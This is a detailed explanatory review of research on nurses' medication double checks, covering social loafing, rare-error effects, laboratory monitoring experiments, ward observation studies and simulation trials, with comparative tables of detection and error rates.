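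A colleague's reputation may matter less than the mistakes one has seen her make. Cymek describes a study, published by Bertović in 2016, in which people searched for flaws in ultrasound images of a copper component that another inspector had already checked. Some were told that this inspector was highly experienced, and others only that there was another inspector. The earlier inspector had found just 66% of the flaws, and the two groups did equally well. Participants could see the inspector's mistakes, which apparently outweighed the claim of experience. A junior nurse seldom sees such mistakes, because she may work beside a senior colleague for months before a serious one occurs in front of her.

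### Errors that seldom occur

Both nurses are looking for errors that usually aren't there. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are prone to the same effect.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* to find out what changes when targets are rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell a target from other things (sensitivity). It did make people need much more evidence before they reported a target (the criterion), so they were readier to decide that nothing was there. The criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Smaller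 studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

If nurses behave in the same way, a nurse who rarely sees a wrong dose can still read the strength on a heparin bag, but she needs a stronger sign of trouble before she stops. This applies even to a nurse working alone, but a double check makes errors rarer still for the second nurse. If 10% of infusions contain an error and the first nurse corrects 80% of those, only about 2% still contain one when the second nurse looks. The better the first nurse is, the fewer errors the second one sees. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, larger drops in how often targets appeared went with larger shifts in the criterion. A second checker could therefore become too ready to approve what she sees, even if she doesn't particularly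 trust her colleague or know what her colleague found.

### When a partner makes people work harder

People sometimes do the opposite of loafing and work harder on a shared task because they expect a partner to do badly, an effect called social compensation. For example, a nurse may redo every calculation when checking a drug for a colleague who is in her first week on the unit.

In an experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), which Cymek also describes, people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. Those who followed a highly reliable reviewer spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable one did not. Domeinski, Wagner and colleagues reported in 2007 that people monitoring an automated system with a weak partner could even increase their effort. Second checkers who behave this way sensibly look hardest at the work of weak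 colleagues, but they let through the occasional mistake by a strong one.

A partner's presence alone can also improve a person's work. Psychologists call this social facilitation and have found it mainly in simple, well-practised tasks. Reading a drug label is such a task, so a nurse may read it more carefully when a colleague is standing next to her.

### Two people watching one machine

Two earlier aviation studies found that two-person crews noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The researchers suspected that people made less effort when paired, but had not measured effort. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) counted how often participants checked an automated process while doing other tasks. Those who believed a crewmate was also monitoring the process checked it less often and were more likely to miss a failure. Participants working alone checked almost everything,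 which made it hard to tell whether a pair would have done better.

*Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, a 2016 paper by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, compared people who were solely responsible for monitoring an automated system with people who had a partner. The 36 participants, nearly all students, spent 48 minutes running a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies by mental arithmetic, changed coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to open two readings. Those with a partner met that person, who then sat at the next workstation behind a partition, and learned that the researchers would evaluate only the pair's joint result.

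| Who monitored | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person, working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person, as half of a pair | 85 | 59% |
| Either member of a pair | 125 | 87% |

The fall from 78% to 59% almost matches the fall from 80% to 60% in the earlier calculation about two nurses. But these figures measure how often people looked. The automated system never failed, so the experiment can't show how many errors anyone would have found. The difference between a pair and a lone participant was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. With only 36 participants, though, they could easily have missed a real gain of nine percentage points.

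The effect also grew with time. People who worked alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less, and most of the pairs' early advantage disappeared. Habit or tiredness can't easily explain this, because both should have affected the lone participants too. Participants with a partner knew that they shared the responsibility, but they reported about as much motivation as those working alone and felt about as liable for the result. Asking nurses whether they feel responsible might therefore not reveal loafing.

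Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether effort was the cause. In two experiments, participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner, again alongside other tasks. Some paired participants expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, while others expected individual feedback. Those who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback each did about as well as people working alone, so as pairs they did better than one person.

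By the earlier break-even calculation, a 25% loss cancels the benefit of a second person only if someone working alone would find at least about 89% of failures. The pairs in Cymek's experiments may have shown no gain because lone participants were already very good at finding failures, because partners missed the same failures, or because the gain was too small to detect.

### One check after another

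In a double check on a ward, one nurse usually prepares the drug and another then verifies it. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022, using a quality-control task that participants did alongside two other tasks. In one experiment, the second person could not see the first person's ratings (a blinded check), and neither became less careful. In the other, the second person could see the ratings and the first person was highly reliable. The second person then checked much less and missed more defects, and did not put the saved effort into the other tasks. The first person was again no less careful, and pairs found more defects than lone participants in both experiments.

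Cymek's 2024 experiments used one task without distractions. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E hidden in visual noise and had to ignore the letter F. A tenth of the images contained an E. Each image was blurred except for a small square around the mouse pointer, so the software could record how much of the image a participant inspected and for how long. To create mild time pressure, the frame around the images changed colour when a search took too long.

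In the blinded experiment, with 60 people in the final analysis, the first and second inspectors searched as much of each image as lone inspectors, for about as long. A lone inspector found 40% of the targets and a pair found 71%. Two people who each found 40%, and whose misses were unrelated, would together find about 64%. The pairs found more than that because both members did slightly better than the lone inspectors, although that difference was not significant. The averages suggest a correlation of only about 0.07 between partners' misses, which probably arose because some letters were harder to see than others.

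In the other experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had placed them herself, marking every target in the first three blocks of images and none in the last, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Targets found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
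| False alarms in the whole experiment | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than the first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also raised far fewer false alarms. On a ward, a false alarm would be a query about a dose that turns out to be right, and a second checker who almost never raises one may be too willing to approve. The first inspectors seemed to take longer than people working alone, although the difference just missed significance. This fits the idea that people try harder when a partner will see their work. At the end of the session, the second inspectors agreed less strongly that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, so Cymek thinks they were at least partly aware of easing off.

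Letting the second person see the first person's result may therefore make the first person more careful and the second less so. In Cymek's experiments the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the last block, pairs found 67% of the targets when the second inspector could see the first inspector's marks and 70% when the second inspector could not.

None of these experiments found that first checkers were less careful. In another of Bertović's studies, inspectors who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as those working alone. This matters because a pair is unlikely to do worse than one nurse unless the first checker slackens. However, Cymek had about 20 people in each group, enough to detect a large difference but not a modest one. Nurses in the randomised simulation *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* did show signs of loafing as first checkers, especially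 those early in their careers.

The experiments don't establish why people who take turns slacken less than people who watch together. Competing tasks can't fully explain this, because Cymek and Manzey's blinded participants also had three tasks to do and kept up their effort. The ease of skipping a check may also matter. In the 2016 control room experiment, a diagnosis disappeared after five seconds if nobody acted on it, so it was easiest to do nothing, whereas in the image search each person had to go through every image. A nurse preparing heparin has to prepare the drug but can skip the second calculation.

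### Telling the causes apart

Only some of the causes would also affect a nurse who checks alone, and the causes ought to have different remedies. The last column of the table is partly inference, because researchers have not tested each remedy against each cause.

| Cause | Affects a nurse checking alone? | Whose check it weakens | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | No | Either nurse's | Expecting feedback on one's own work |
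| Diffusion of responsibility | No | Either nurse's | Making one nurse clearly answerable |
| Automatic checking | Yes | Either nurse's | Changing the routine |
| Priming and confirmation bias | Only if someone has told her what to expect | Mainly the second checker's | Hiding the first nurse's result |
| Deference to seniority | No | Mainly the junior nurse's | Not knowing who prepared the drug, or having seen seniors make mistakes |
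| Rare errors | Yes | Both, the second checker's more | Meeting errors more often |

Individual feedback was a good test of effort in Cymek's 2018 experiment because participants expected to receive it only after the experiment, so it could not have taught them anything while they worked. If people find more failures merely because they expect someone to look at their own results, they already had the ability and were not using it.

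Other kinds of feedback can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made them even more inclined to decide that nothing was there, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that they had been right when they decided this. If a hospital gave nurses feedback on every uneventful dose, they might therefore feel more accountable but also more certain that errors are rare.

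Hiding the first checker's result removes both the suggested answer and the evidence that the first checker is reliable, so if the second checker does better, either priming or trust could have been the problem. Comparing a reliable partner with an unreliable one helps to separate the two explanations. Conte and Jacobs's participants became less careful only when checking after a reliable reviewer, which points to trust, since an unreliable reviewer's answers would have been just as suggestive.

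If neither change helps, the nurses may be missing errors because they so rarely see one, because the check has become automatic, or because both lack the same piece of knowledge. Two nurses who don't know that the unit stocks heparin in two strengths will both approve 28.8, however carefully and independently they check. If a nurse working alone made the same mistake on the same infusion, that would show that a colleague's presence was not to blame.

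### From students to nurses

The Berlin participants were mostly students who earned €15 or €20, or course credit, for about an hour's work, and no patient depended on them. People loaf less on tasks they value, so nurses may loaf less than the students did. Cymek expects the opposite, because people in a laboratory feel observed and a nurse on a night shift may not. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger.

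In one respect, the less favourable experiments are closer to intensive care. A nurse there usually has several things to attend to at once, like the participants in the simulated chemical plant. Second checkers eased off much more in Cymek and Manzey's three-task experiment than in Cymek's image search. Cymek suspects that workload was the reason but notes that the two studies also differed in other ways. A second nurse may also arrive while the first is still drawing up the drug, so that they work side by side, more like the two people who monitored one machine.

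Errors may be more common on wards than targets are in laboratory studies of rare targets. Milic and colleagues cite two studies that found errors in 20–25% of doses, whereas 10% of the images in Cymek's experiments contained a target. But few of the drug errors harm the patient. A nurse watching mainly for dangerous ones, such as heparin at twice the intended dose, may go months without seeing one.

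The length of exposure also differs. In Cymek's blinded experiment, participants sped up from an average of 8.8 seconds per image in the first block to 6.9 in the last, whether or not they had a partner. A hospital that found its nurses double-checking quickly could not tell from the times alone whether they were loafing or well practised. People can also pay less attention without speeding up. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) found that people who followed a robot inspector searched as long as people working alone but detected fewer of the defects the robot had missed.

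The partners in the 2016 and 2024 laboratory experiments also differed from colleagues on a ward. They sat behind partitions, could not talk to each other, and had no rank or shared history. Those conditions suit a study of effort, but they leave out most of what primes a nurse or makes her reluctant to contradict someone. The experiments can't predict how a junior nurse will check a pump while a senior colleague waits beside it for her to agree.

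## Do wards that double-check make fewer errors?

Ward studies include most of what the laboratory experiments left out, such as real patients, differences in rank and a colleague waiting for an answer. The largest one followed nurses in a Sydney children's hospital. When the rules required a double check, nurses made about as many errors on doses that got one as on doses that didn't. When double-checking was optional, they made fewer errors on the doses that were double-checked. Neither result shows whether nurses look less carefully when a colleague will check, because other causes can produce the same error rates.

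### 5,140 doses in Sydney

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues sent seven observers, all qualified in nursing or pharmacy, to nine medical and surgical wards over 22 weeks. The observers shadowed 298 nurses, more than 95% of the staff on the wards, as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. They recorded the drug, the dose and how the nurses checked it, but did not see the patient's chart. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared these records with the charts. Any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except giving a dose at the wrong time.

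Hospital policy required an independent double check for most drugs, and a flow chart set out each nurse's steps. The requirement covered 3,563 of the observed doses, and nurses completed a double check on 93.5% of them. But only 36 of these checks, 1% of the number required, were independent. In all the others, one nurse primed the other at some point. For the remaining 6.5% of doses, nurses did an incomplete double check or none, and Westbrook and colleagues counted these as single-checked.

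| | Check required, single-checked | Check required, double-checked | Check optional, single-checked | Check optional, double-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 231 | 3,332 | 1,161 | 416 |
| Errors per 100 doses | 71 | 72 | 37 | 29 |
| Doses with any error | 42.4% | 40.5% | 33.7% | 26.2% |
| Doses with a moderate or serious error | 13.4% | 11.3% | 6.6% | 7.5% |

The hospital required double-checks for the drugs that are hardest to give correctly, which is why double-checked doses had 67 errors per 100 and single-checked doses had 42. Pooling all the doses would misleadingly make it look as if double-checking caused errors.

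Westbrook and colleagues therefore analysed the two kinds of dose separately. They compared the odds of an error (the chance that a dose contains one, divided by the chance that it doesn't), adjusting for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and working conditions. Where the policy required a check, double-checked doses had 11% lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.89). The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.65 to 1.21. With only 231 single-checked doses for comparison, the study could not rule out either a fair-sized benefit or slight harm.

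These results don't show the benefit that the reliability formula predicts. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, two nurses missed 12 errors for every 20 that one nurse would have missed. A reduction of that size in Sydney would have meant an odds ratio of about 0.46, well outside the interval. Either the two nurses' misses overlapped more than that, or the nurses looked less carefully, or many of the errors were ones a second nurse couldn't catch.

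The checks also took a lot of nursing time. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each one (7.9 for intravenous drugs and 5.5 for others), or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. That excludes the time the first nurse spent looking for the second. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the hospital used 133 nursing hours a day on second checks, at a cost of about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. The time needed varies a lot between wards, however, and an older study on a geriatric ward put the time saved by single-checking at only 17 hours per 1,000 doses.

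Six minutes is much longer than a nurse needs to give a cursory confirmation, but it may include time the second nurse spent standing by while the first drew up the drug. The observers timed the second nurse from when she joined her colleague until the check was complete.

### When nurses chose to double-check

The hospital left double-checking optional for drugs it considered safer, such as creams, vitamins, inhalers and some oral antibiotics. Nurses still double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses of these drugs. The double-checked doses had lower odds of an error than the rest (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so independence can't explain the lower odds.

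One explanation is that nurses pay attention to a check they have asked for but do the checks required all day without much thought. Westbrook and colleagues think that nurses' own judgement about when to check deserves further study. However, a rough comparison of the odds ratios, 0.89 and 0.71, gives a p-value of about 0.3, so chance could easily account for the difference. Double-checking may have had the same modest benefit in both groups, perhaps cutting the odds of an error by a fifth.

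Nurses also chose which doses to double-check, so those doses may have differed from the rest in other ways. If nurses asked for a colleague when they sensed a risk, the double-checked doses were probably already more error-prone, and the comparison would understate the benefit of double-checking. But a nurse who senses a risk may also read the order more slowly before she calls anyone, and the dose would then be right because of her own care rather than the colleague's check.

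Spare time could produce the same pattern, because a nurse with time to find a colleague also has time to measure a dose properly. When double-checking was optional, nurses were doing other tasks during 11% of the doses they double-checked and 20% of those they single-checked. The analysis allowed for multitasking, but the number of tasks a nurse is doing is only a partial measure of how rushed she is. Habit may matter too, since nurses who prepare several drugs together may give them all the same check. On some wards, the odds of an optional double-check were about a third of those on the reference ward, even after allowing for differences between the nurses.

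Inexperience is a weaker explanation. When double-checking was optional, nurses in their first two years gave 26% of the double-checked doses and 18% of the others. But Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Factors Associated with Medication Administration Errors in Children*, analysed the same observations and found no link between errors and a nurse's age, grade or experience.

Dose errors were much less common when nurses double-checked, at 17 per 100 doses compared with 29, but all other errors together were slightly more common, at about 12 compared with 8. If a second check had made both nurses more attentive overall, the other errors should have fallen too. The second nurse may be good at spotting a wrong amount, or nurses may have double-checked drugs whose doses are easier to get right.

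Nearly all the reduction was in errors that the reviewer rated minor. Moderate or serious errors occurred in 7.5% of the double-checked doses and 6.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the second check caused the whole improvement, each error avoided took nurses a little over an hour of checking, and most of those errors were unlikely to do much harm.

### What a second nurse can and can't catch

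Some of the errors in Sydney happened after the second nurse had finished checking, or involved things she was unlikely to check. The 2024 analysis, which also counted doses given at the wrong time, found at least one error in 77% of intravenous injections and 65% of intravenous infusions. Nurses gave 68% of the injections faster than recommended. They push the syringe plunger by hand, and the colleague who checked the contents may already have left. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses double-checked the speed of such injections only 71% of the time in the British children's hospital that Alsulami and colleagues observed.

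Another common error was diluting an infusion with the wrong volume of fluid, in 44% of cases. If a ward habitually uses a different volume from the one in the instructions, the second nurse will approve that volume because she would have used it herself. Errors like these narrow the gap in error rates between single-checked and double-checked doses, however attentive the nurses are.

The Sydney method also missed one benefit of checking, because it treated the doctor's order as correct. It recorded no error when a nurse followed a wrong order exactly, and it did not count the times nurses caught a wrong order and had it changed. Such catches may be common. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What do double-check routines actually detect?*, observed nurses' double checks before chemotherapy was given. Three-quarters of the inconsistencies they found came from inappropriate orders.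 Nurses found half of the inconsistencies from their own knowledge and half by noticing that the order and the drug label did not match. These findings led to 33 corrective or follow-up actions.

Nurses who catch a bad order by asking whether it makes sense are doing the thoughtful kind of check that ISMP recommends. But a nurse working alone with the same knowledge might have asked the same question.

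### Thirteen older studies

Research before the Sydney study was thin. Koyama, Maddox, Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed the studies published up to October 2018. They found 13 and rated three as good. One of the three measured only how often nurses completed the checks, and another was a randomised simulation that the reviewers counted as showing no association between double-checking and errors.

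The third study, by Härkänen and colleagues (2015) in Finland, is the strongest ward evidence in favour of double-checking. Observers watched 32 nurses give 1,058 doses on four adult wards, and nurses double-checked 81% of them. The odds of an error were less than half as high for double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.44, interval 0.27 to 0.72). As in Sydney, nurses were not randomly assigned to double-check, so the result may partly reflect who had time to check and which doses they chose. Koyama and colleagues write that the Finnish researchers described the checks as independent, but Westbrook and colleagues write that the researchers did not define them.

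Adherence to double-checking ranged from 52% to 97% in the 13 studies, but these figures depend on what researchers counted. The 97% came from 12 newly graduated Australian nurses preparing drugs in the medication room. Zhao and colleagues report that the same nurses double-checked only 80% of the time at the bedside, because it meant an extra step and took longer. Few of the studies recorded whether the checks were independent, and five relied at least partly on staff to report their own errors.

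None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Measuring it would take a very large study, because most errors do no harm. In Sydney, 67 of the 5,137 doses in the 2024 analysis contained errors that harmed a child. At that rate, researchers would have to observe roughly 11,000 doses in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 30% reduction. Even that would probably be too few to detect a reduction in the rare catastrophic errors that hospitals often hope to prevent by requiring a double check.

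Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that independent double checks are worth the effort if hospitals use them judiciously. Westbrook and colleagues answered that the evidence doesn't support this. The two sides are largely discussing different practices, since ISMP recommends a few independent checks, whereas the Sydney observers saw thousands of primed checks and only 43 independent ones. The Sydney results are therefore weak evidence against ISMP's advice, but better evidence that a hospital which requires independent checks for most of its drugs will mostly get primed ones.

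### Reported errors and real errors

Many hospitals judge their safety by the errors that staff report. The Italian survey *Medical error in neonatal units* used such figures, asking 89 units how many medication errors they had in 2020. Eight of the 30 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug reported five or more errors, compared with 24 of the 35 that checked only high-alert drugs (in one of these, a pharmacist did the check). The odds ratio was 6.00, with an interval from 2.11 to 18.6. At face value, this is strong evidence for double-checking every drug.

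But the units that checked no drugs didn't do worst, as they should have if less checking led to more errors. Only 9 of those 24 units reported five or more errors, a share not significantly different from that of the units that checked every drug. It would be strange if checking only the dangerous drugs led to more errors than checking none.

Differences in reporting are a better explanation. Units were more likely to report five or more errors if they had an electronic reporting system (odds ratio 4.75) or allowed anonymous reports (3.11). Units in northern Italy were far more likely to report that many than those in the south and islands (14.5). Units that have worked out which drugs most need a second check may also be more likely to count their errors. The researchers analysed each factor separately, so it is unclear how much of the sixfold difference would remain after allowing for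 the others. They suggested at one point that limited checks are better at detecting errors, and at another that the data support more thorough checking.

Most of the units reported fewer than five errors for the whole year. In *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, observers watched nurses give 1,093 doses in neonatal intensive care and found errors in 68% of them. At that rate, a unit would reach five errors within about eight doses. The observers counted many things that few nurses would report, such as giving a drug too fast or at the wrong time, and only one dose contained the wrong drug. Even so, the Italian figures must leave out most errors.

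Staff report an error only if they notice it, recognise it as an error and take the time to write it up. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, looked for incident reports on 2,883 administration errors recorded by observers. They found none, although 144 of the errors had harmed a child. Often, staff had not noticed the error. In a separate audit of prescribing errors, staff had noticed 580 of the 2,224 potentially serious ones and reported 25.

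Reported errors are a particularly poor guide to complacency. Two nurses who check an infusion properly may catch and report an error that two who only glance at it would miss, so the more careful ward can seem more dangerous.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (Machado, Henrique and colleagues, 2024) examined 452 prescriptions at a hospital in Rio de Janeiro. At least one dose was missing from 11 of the 260 prescriptions with a recorded double check (4%) and from 27 of the 192 without one (14%). The researchers describe this as a 30% reduction, but their ratio of 0.30 means that omissions were 70% less common.

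This is rare evidence from intensive care, and it favours double-checking. But it relies on paperwork to identify both double checks and omitted doses. A double check counted if the nurse had stamped and dated the prescription, and a dose counted as omitted if nobody had ticked it off, or if somebody had circled it without giving a reason. A nurse who is careful with forms will both stamp and tick, so stamped prescriptions would have fewer recorded omissions even if the check prevented nothing. The comparison also did not adjust for differences between patients, although omissions became more common with each extra antibiotic prescribed. Still, a second look at a prescription could well reveal a missed dose, which is easier to see than a wrong pump rate.

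### Why error rates can't identify complacency

Even perfect counts of the errors that reach patients could not show whether a second checker makes nurses complacent. Suppose that three wards each give 1,000 infusions, 100 of which contain an error, as in the earlier example. On the first ward, one nurse checks alone and finds 80% of the errors. On the second, two nurses rely on each other and each finds about 55%. On the third, two nurses each find 80% but always miss the same errors. About 20 errors reach patients on each ward, assuming the nurses on the second ward miss errors independently.

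| Ward | Errors the first nurse leaves | Errors the second nurse catches | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nurse checks alone | 20 | None, as there is no second nurse | 20 |
| Two nurses who count on each other | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Two nurses who overlook the same errors | 20 | 0 | 20 |

An observer who records only what the patient receives will see the same result on all three wards, even though they need different remedies.

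Second checkers on the ward with complacent nurses would catch the most errors, 25 in every 1,000 infusions, and would reasonably conclude that the double check works. Counts of the errors that double checks detect, like the one by Pfeiffer and colleagues, can't show whether double-checking reduces errors, because a second nurse catches more when the first has been less careful.

To tell these wards apart, researchers would have to record each dose after the first nurse has finished and before the second nurse looks, then compare it with what the same nurses prepare when no check will follow. None of the ward studies here did this. The closest was a study, which Koyama and colleagues rated as poor, that counted how many errors got past different kinds of check in 12 rural American hospitals. Nine of 10 errors got past a double check and 16 of 23 got past a single check, but these numbers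 are far too small to show a difference.

Being observed may also make nurses rely less on each other's checks. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, people stopped slacking when they expected feedback on their own results. An observed nurse knows that somebody is recording her own work, whether or not a colleague will check it too. Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their nurses more careful, although they think the effect wore off over several months. If it didn't, nurses in Sydney may rely on each other more on an ordinary day than the study suggests. The observers did not visit intensive care, so the study can't show whether nurses there rely on each other in the same way.

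## When errors are planted, do two nurses find more than one?

On a ward, researchers have to work out afterwards which doses were wrong, but in a simulation they plant the errors themselves and can count how many each nurse finds. They can also decide who checks alone and who checks with a colleague, whereas nurses on a ward often choose which doses to double-check. Three simulations have compared one nurse with two, and pairs found more errors in all three. In the largest, published in March 2026, the pairs still fell well short of what the reliability formula predicts. Nurses in their first five years also found fewer errors when a colleague was going to check after them.

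### A wrong vial and a wrong dose

In the simulation closest to intensive care, reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018), 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses cared for a simulated adult with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to give either insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, or midazolam, a sedative that one nurse could check alone. They planted two errors: a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

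| Planted error | One nurse checking (midazolam) | Two nurses checking (insulin) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% found it | 100% found it | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |
| Dose wrong for the patient's weight | 9% found it | 33% found it | 5.0 (0.90 to 27.74) |

Koyama and colleagues count this trial as showing no significant association between double-checking and errors, while ISMP counts it as evidence in favour of double-checking. The numbers are small enough to allow both readings. The odds ratios and intervals fit detection rates of 7 in 21 with double-checking against 2 in 22 with single checking for the dose error, and 11 in 11 against 7 in 13 for the vial error. If one or two more of the nurses checking alone had noticed the wrong dose, the difference would look much less impressive.

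The pairs also did better than two independent nurses should. If one nurse finds 9% of dose errors and 54% of wrong vials, two nurses whose misses are unrelated should find about 17% and 79%. Chance could explain the extra catches, but so could the difference in drugs. Koyama and colleagues note that nurses may take more care with insulin than with midazolam whatever the policy. The nurses may also have taken the policy as a sign that insulin was dangerous, which is how two-thirds of the Swiss cancer nurses saw double-check requirements. Because the two groups handled different drugs, the trial can't separate the effect of a second nurse from the effect of insulin.

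Two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose. Pfeiffer (2020) argues that the two planted errors call for different kinds of work. Comparing a vial with an order is fairly mechanical and needs attention, whereas finding an error in the order itself needs critical thinking. If the doctor in the heparin example had ordered twice the proper dose for an 80-kilogram patient, the bag, the label and the pump would all match the order, and only a nurse who asked whether the dose made sense would catch the error. If neither nurse asked, both would miss it, however carefully they checked.

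Some pairs also let through errors that one nurse had noticed. ISMP reports that in some cases a more experienced second nurse talked a less experienced first nurse out of acting on her suspicion. A count of the errors that reached the patient makes such a pair look inattentive, although the first nurse was vigilant and right.

### Twenty-one nurses at a children's hospital

Alsulami (2013), in *Medication errors in children*, describes a smaller simulation at the British children's hospital where he had found that a second nurse seldom calculated the dose independently. The hospital double-checked every drug, and he thought it unethical to change that without good evidence, so he used dummy patients in an empty bed space on a medical ward. Each dummy had a wristband and a cannula (a tube into a vein), and the nurses prepared real medicines. Of 120 nurses invited, 21 took part. Nineteen did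 one session alone and another with a colleague, on different days and with different patients, and the other two did only one session.

Alsulami based the planted errors on incidents that staff had reported at the hospital. One child was due for paracetamol but had already had a dose two hours earlier. For a baby, the doctor had ordered intravenous metronidazole, an antibiotic, but had written the rectal dose. A boy with a penicillin allergy had an order for cefuroxime, a related antibiotic that the nurse should not have given without asking the doctor.

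Nurses checking alone found 49 of 76 errors (64%), and pairs found 37 of 42 (88%). Two nurses who each found 64% and whose misses were unrelated would together find 87%, almost exactly the rate for these pairs. The result shows no sign of nurses loafing or of both nurses in a pair tending to miss the same errors.

The nurses checking alone were at a disadvantage, though. Only one of them had ever worked under single checking. Most of the others looked up each step in the children's drug reference book and tried to get reassurance from the researchers. One nurse with 20 years' experience had never given a drug without a colleague's check. Another refused to do the solo session because she did not feel able to prepare intravenous drugs by herself. Nurses used to working alone might have found more than 64% of the errors. The predicted rate for a pair would then be higher than 87%, and these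 pairs might have fallen short of it.

The order of the sessions also mattered. Alsulami gave nurses feedback after each session, so he expected them to do better in the second. But nurses who worked in pairs first found 93% of errors, then only 60% when they worked alone. Those who worked alone first found 72%, then 77% with a colleague. The first sessions are the fairer comparison because nobody had yet had feedback, and in those the pairs again did much better, finding 93% of errors against 72%.

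Pairs missed five errors, and four of these involved the cefuroxime order, which nurses working alone also often missed. Both nurses in these pairs seem to have lacked the same knowledge, and a second nurse adds little if neither knows that a penicillin allergy can matter for cefuroxime.

Alsulami also recorded the nurses' own mistakes, four in the 20 solo sessions and one in the 10 paired sessions. One nurse working alone mixed an antibiotic for a five-day-old baby with the wrong volume of fluid, then gave 1.8 millilitres instead of 0.9. The pair's mistake was an unlabelled saline syringe. The numbers are too small to compare rates, but the dosing error was much more serious than the missing label.

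Pairs took about as long as single nurses to give the drugs, typically 16 to 25 minutes per patient, so they used roughly twice the nursing time.

### Eighty-two nurses, alone and in pairs

Westbrook, who led the ward study in Sydney, and colleagues reported a much larger trial in *BMJ Quality & Safety* on 13 March 2026. It involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in 41 two-hour simulations, with two nurses in each. Both nurses checked drugs alone for part of the session and did independent double checks for the rest. Hardly any of the double checks in the Sydney study had been independent. The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions and the sets of medicines. This removes the main weakness of the Douglass trial, in which each condition had its own drug.

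Across 1,160 doses, the nurses detected planted errors in 72.2% of 640 opportunities. They detected 66.3% when checking alone (95% interval 60.9% to 71.4%) and 77.7% in independent double checks (72.9% to 81.9%). The relative increase in detection with double-checking was 17% before adjustment for other differences and 11% after it (ratio 1.11, interval 1.01 to 1.21).

By those percentages, a single nurse missed about 34 of every 100 planted errors and a pair missed about 22, or about a third fewer. However, pairs took an average of 4.96 minutes longer on each set of medicines (interval 2.10 to 7.83).

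But only nurses with at least five years in clinical work clearly gained. They found 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in double checks, with an adjusted ratio of 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44). Nurses with less than five years found 73.0% alone and 67.0% in double checks. Their adjusted ratio was 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11), so the data fit either a small loss or a small gain. The difference between the two ratios is unlikely to be due to chance (a rough comparison gives a p-value below 0.01), although the analysis by experience was secondary.

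The newer nurses did better than the experienced ones when both worked alone. In her Hospital + Healthcare article, Westbrook calls the difference statistically significant but doesn't explain it. Newer nurses may follow the steps more closely because they have had less time to get into the habit of reading labels without thinking. If so, experience makes a nurse more useful as a second checker but somewhat worse when checking alone. Part of the experienced nurses' apparent gain from a second check may also be due to chance, if they happened to score unusually low alone.

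### What independence would have produced

The reliability formula gives the detection rate expected from two nurses who miss errors independently and each check as carefully as they would alone. The table compares that rate with the trial's results.

| | All nurses | Under five years' experience | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nurse checking alone | 66.3% | 73.0% | 63.2% |
| Pair, if misses are unrelated and effort unchanged | 88.6% | 92.7% | 86.5% |
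| Pair, as measured | 77.7% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 10.9 | 25.7 | 4.0 |

Independent double checks therefore produced about half the expected gain (11.4 points out of 22.3). Sampling error is unlikely to explain the overall shortfall. Even if the true rate for nurses working alone were only 60.9%, the bottom of their interval, a pair would still be expected to find 84.7%, which is above the top of the pairs' interval. The same holds for the newer nurses, whose pairs would be expected to find at least 86.8%, while the top of their interval is 75.4%. For the experienced nurses, the intervals overlap, so their four-point shortfall may be due to chance.

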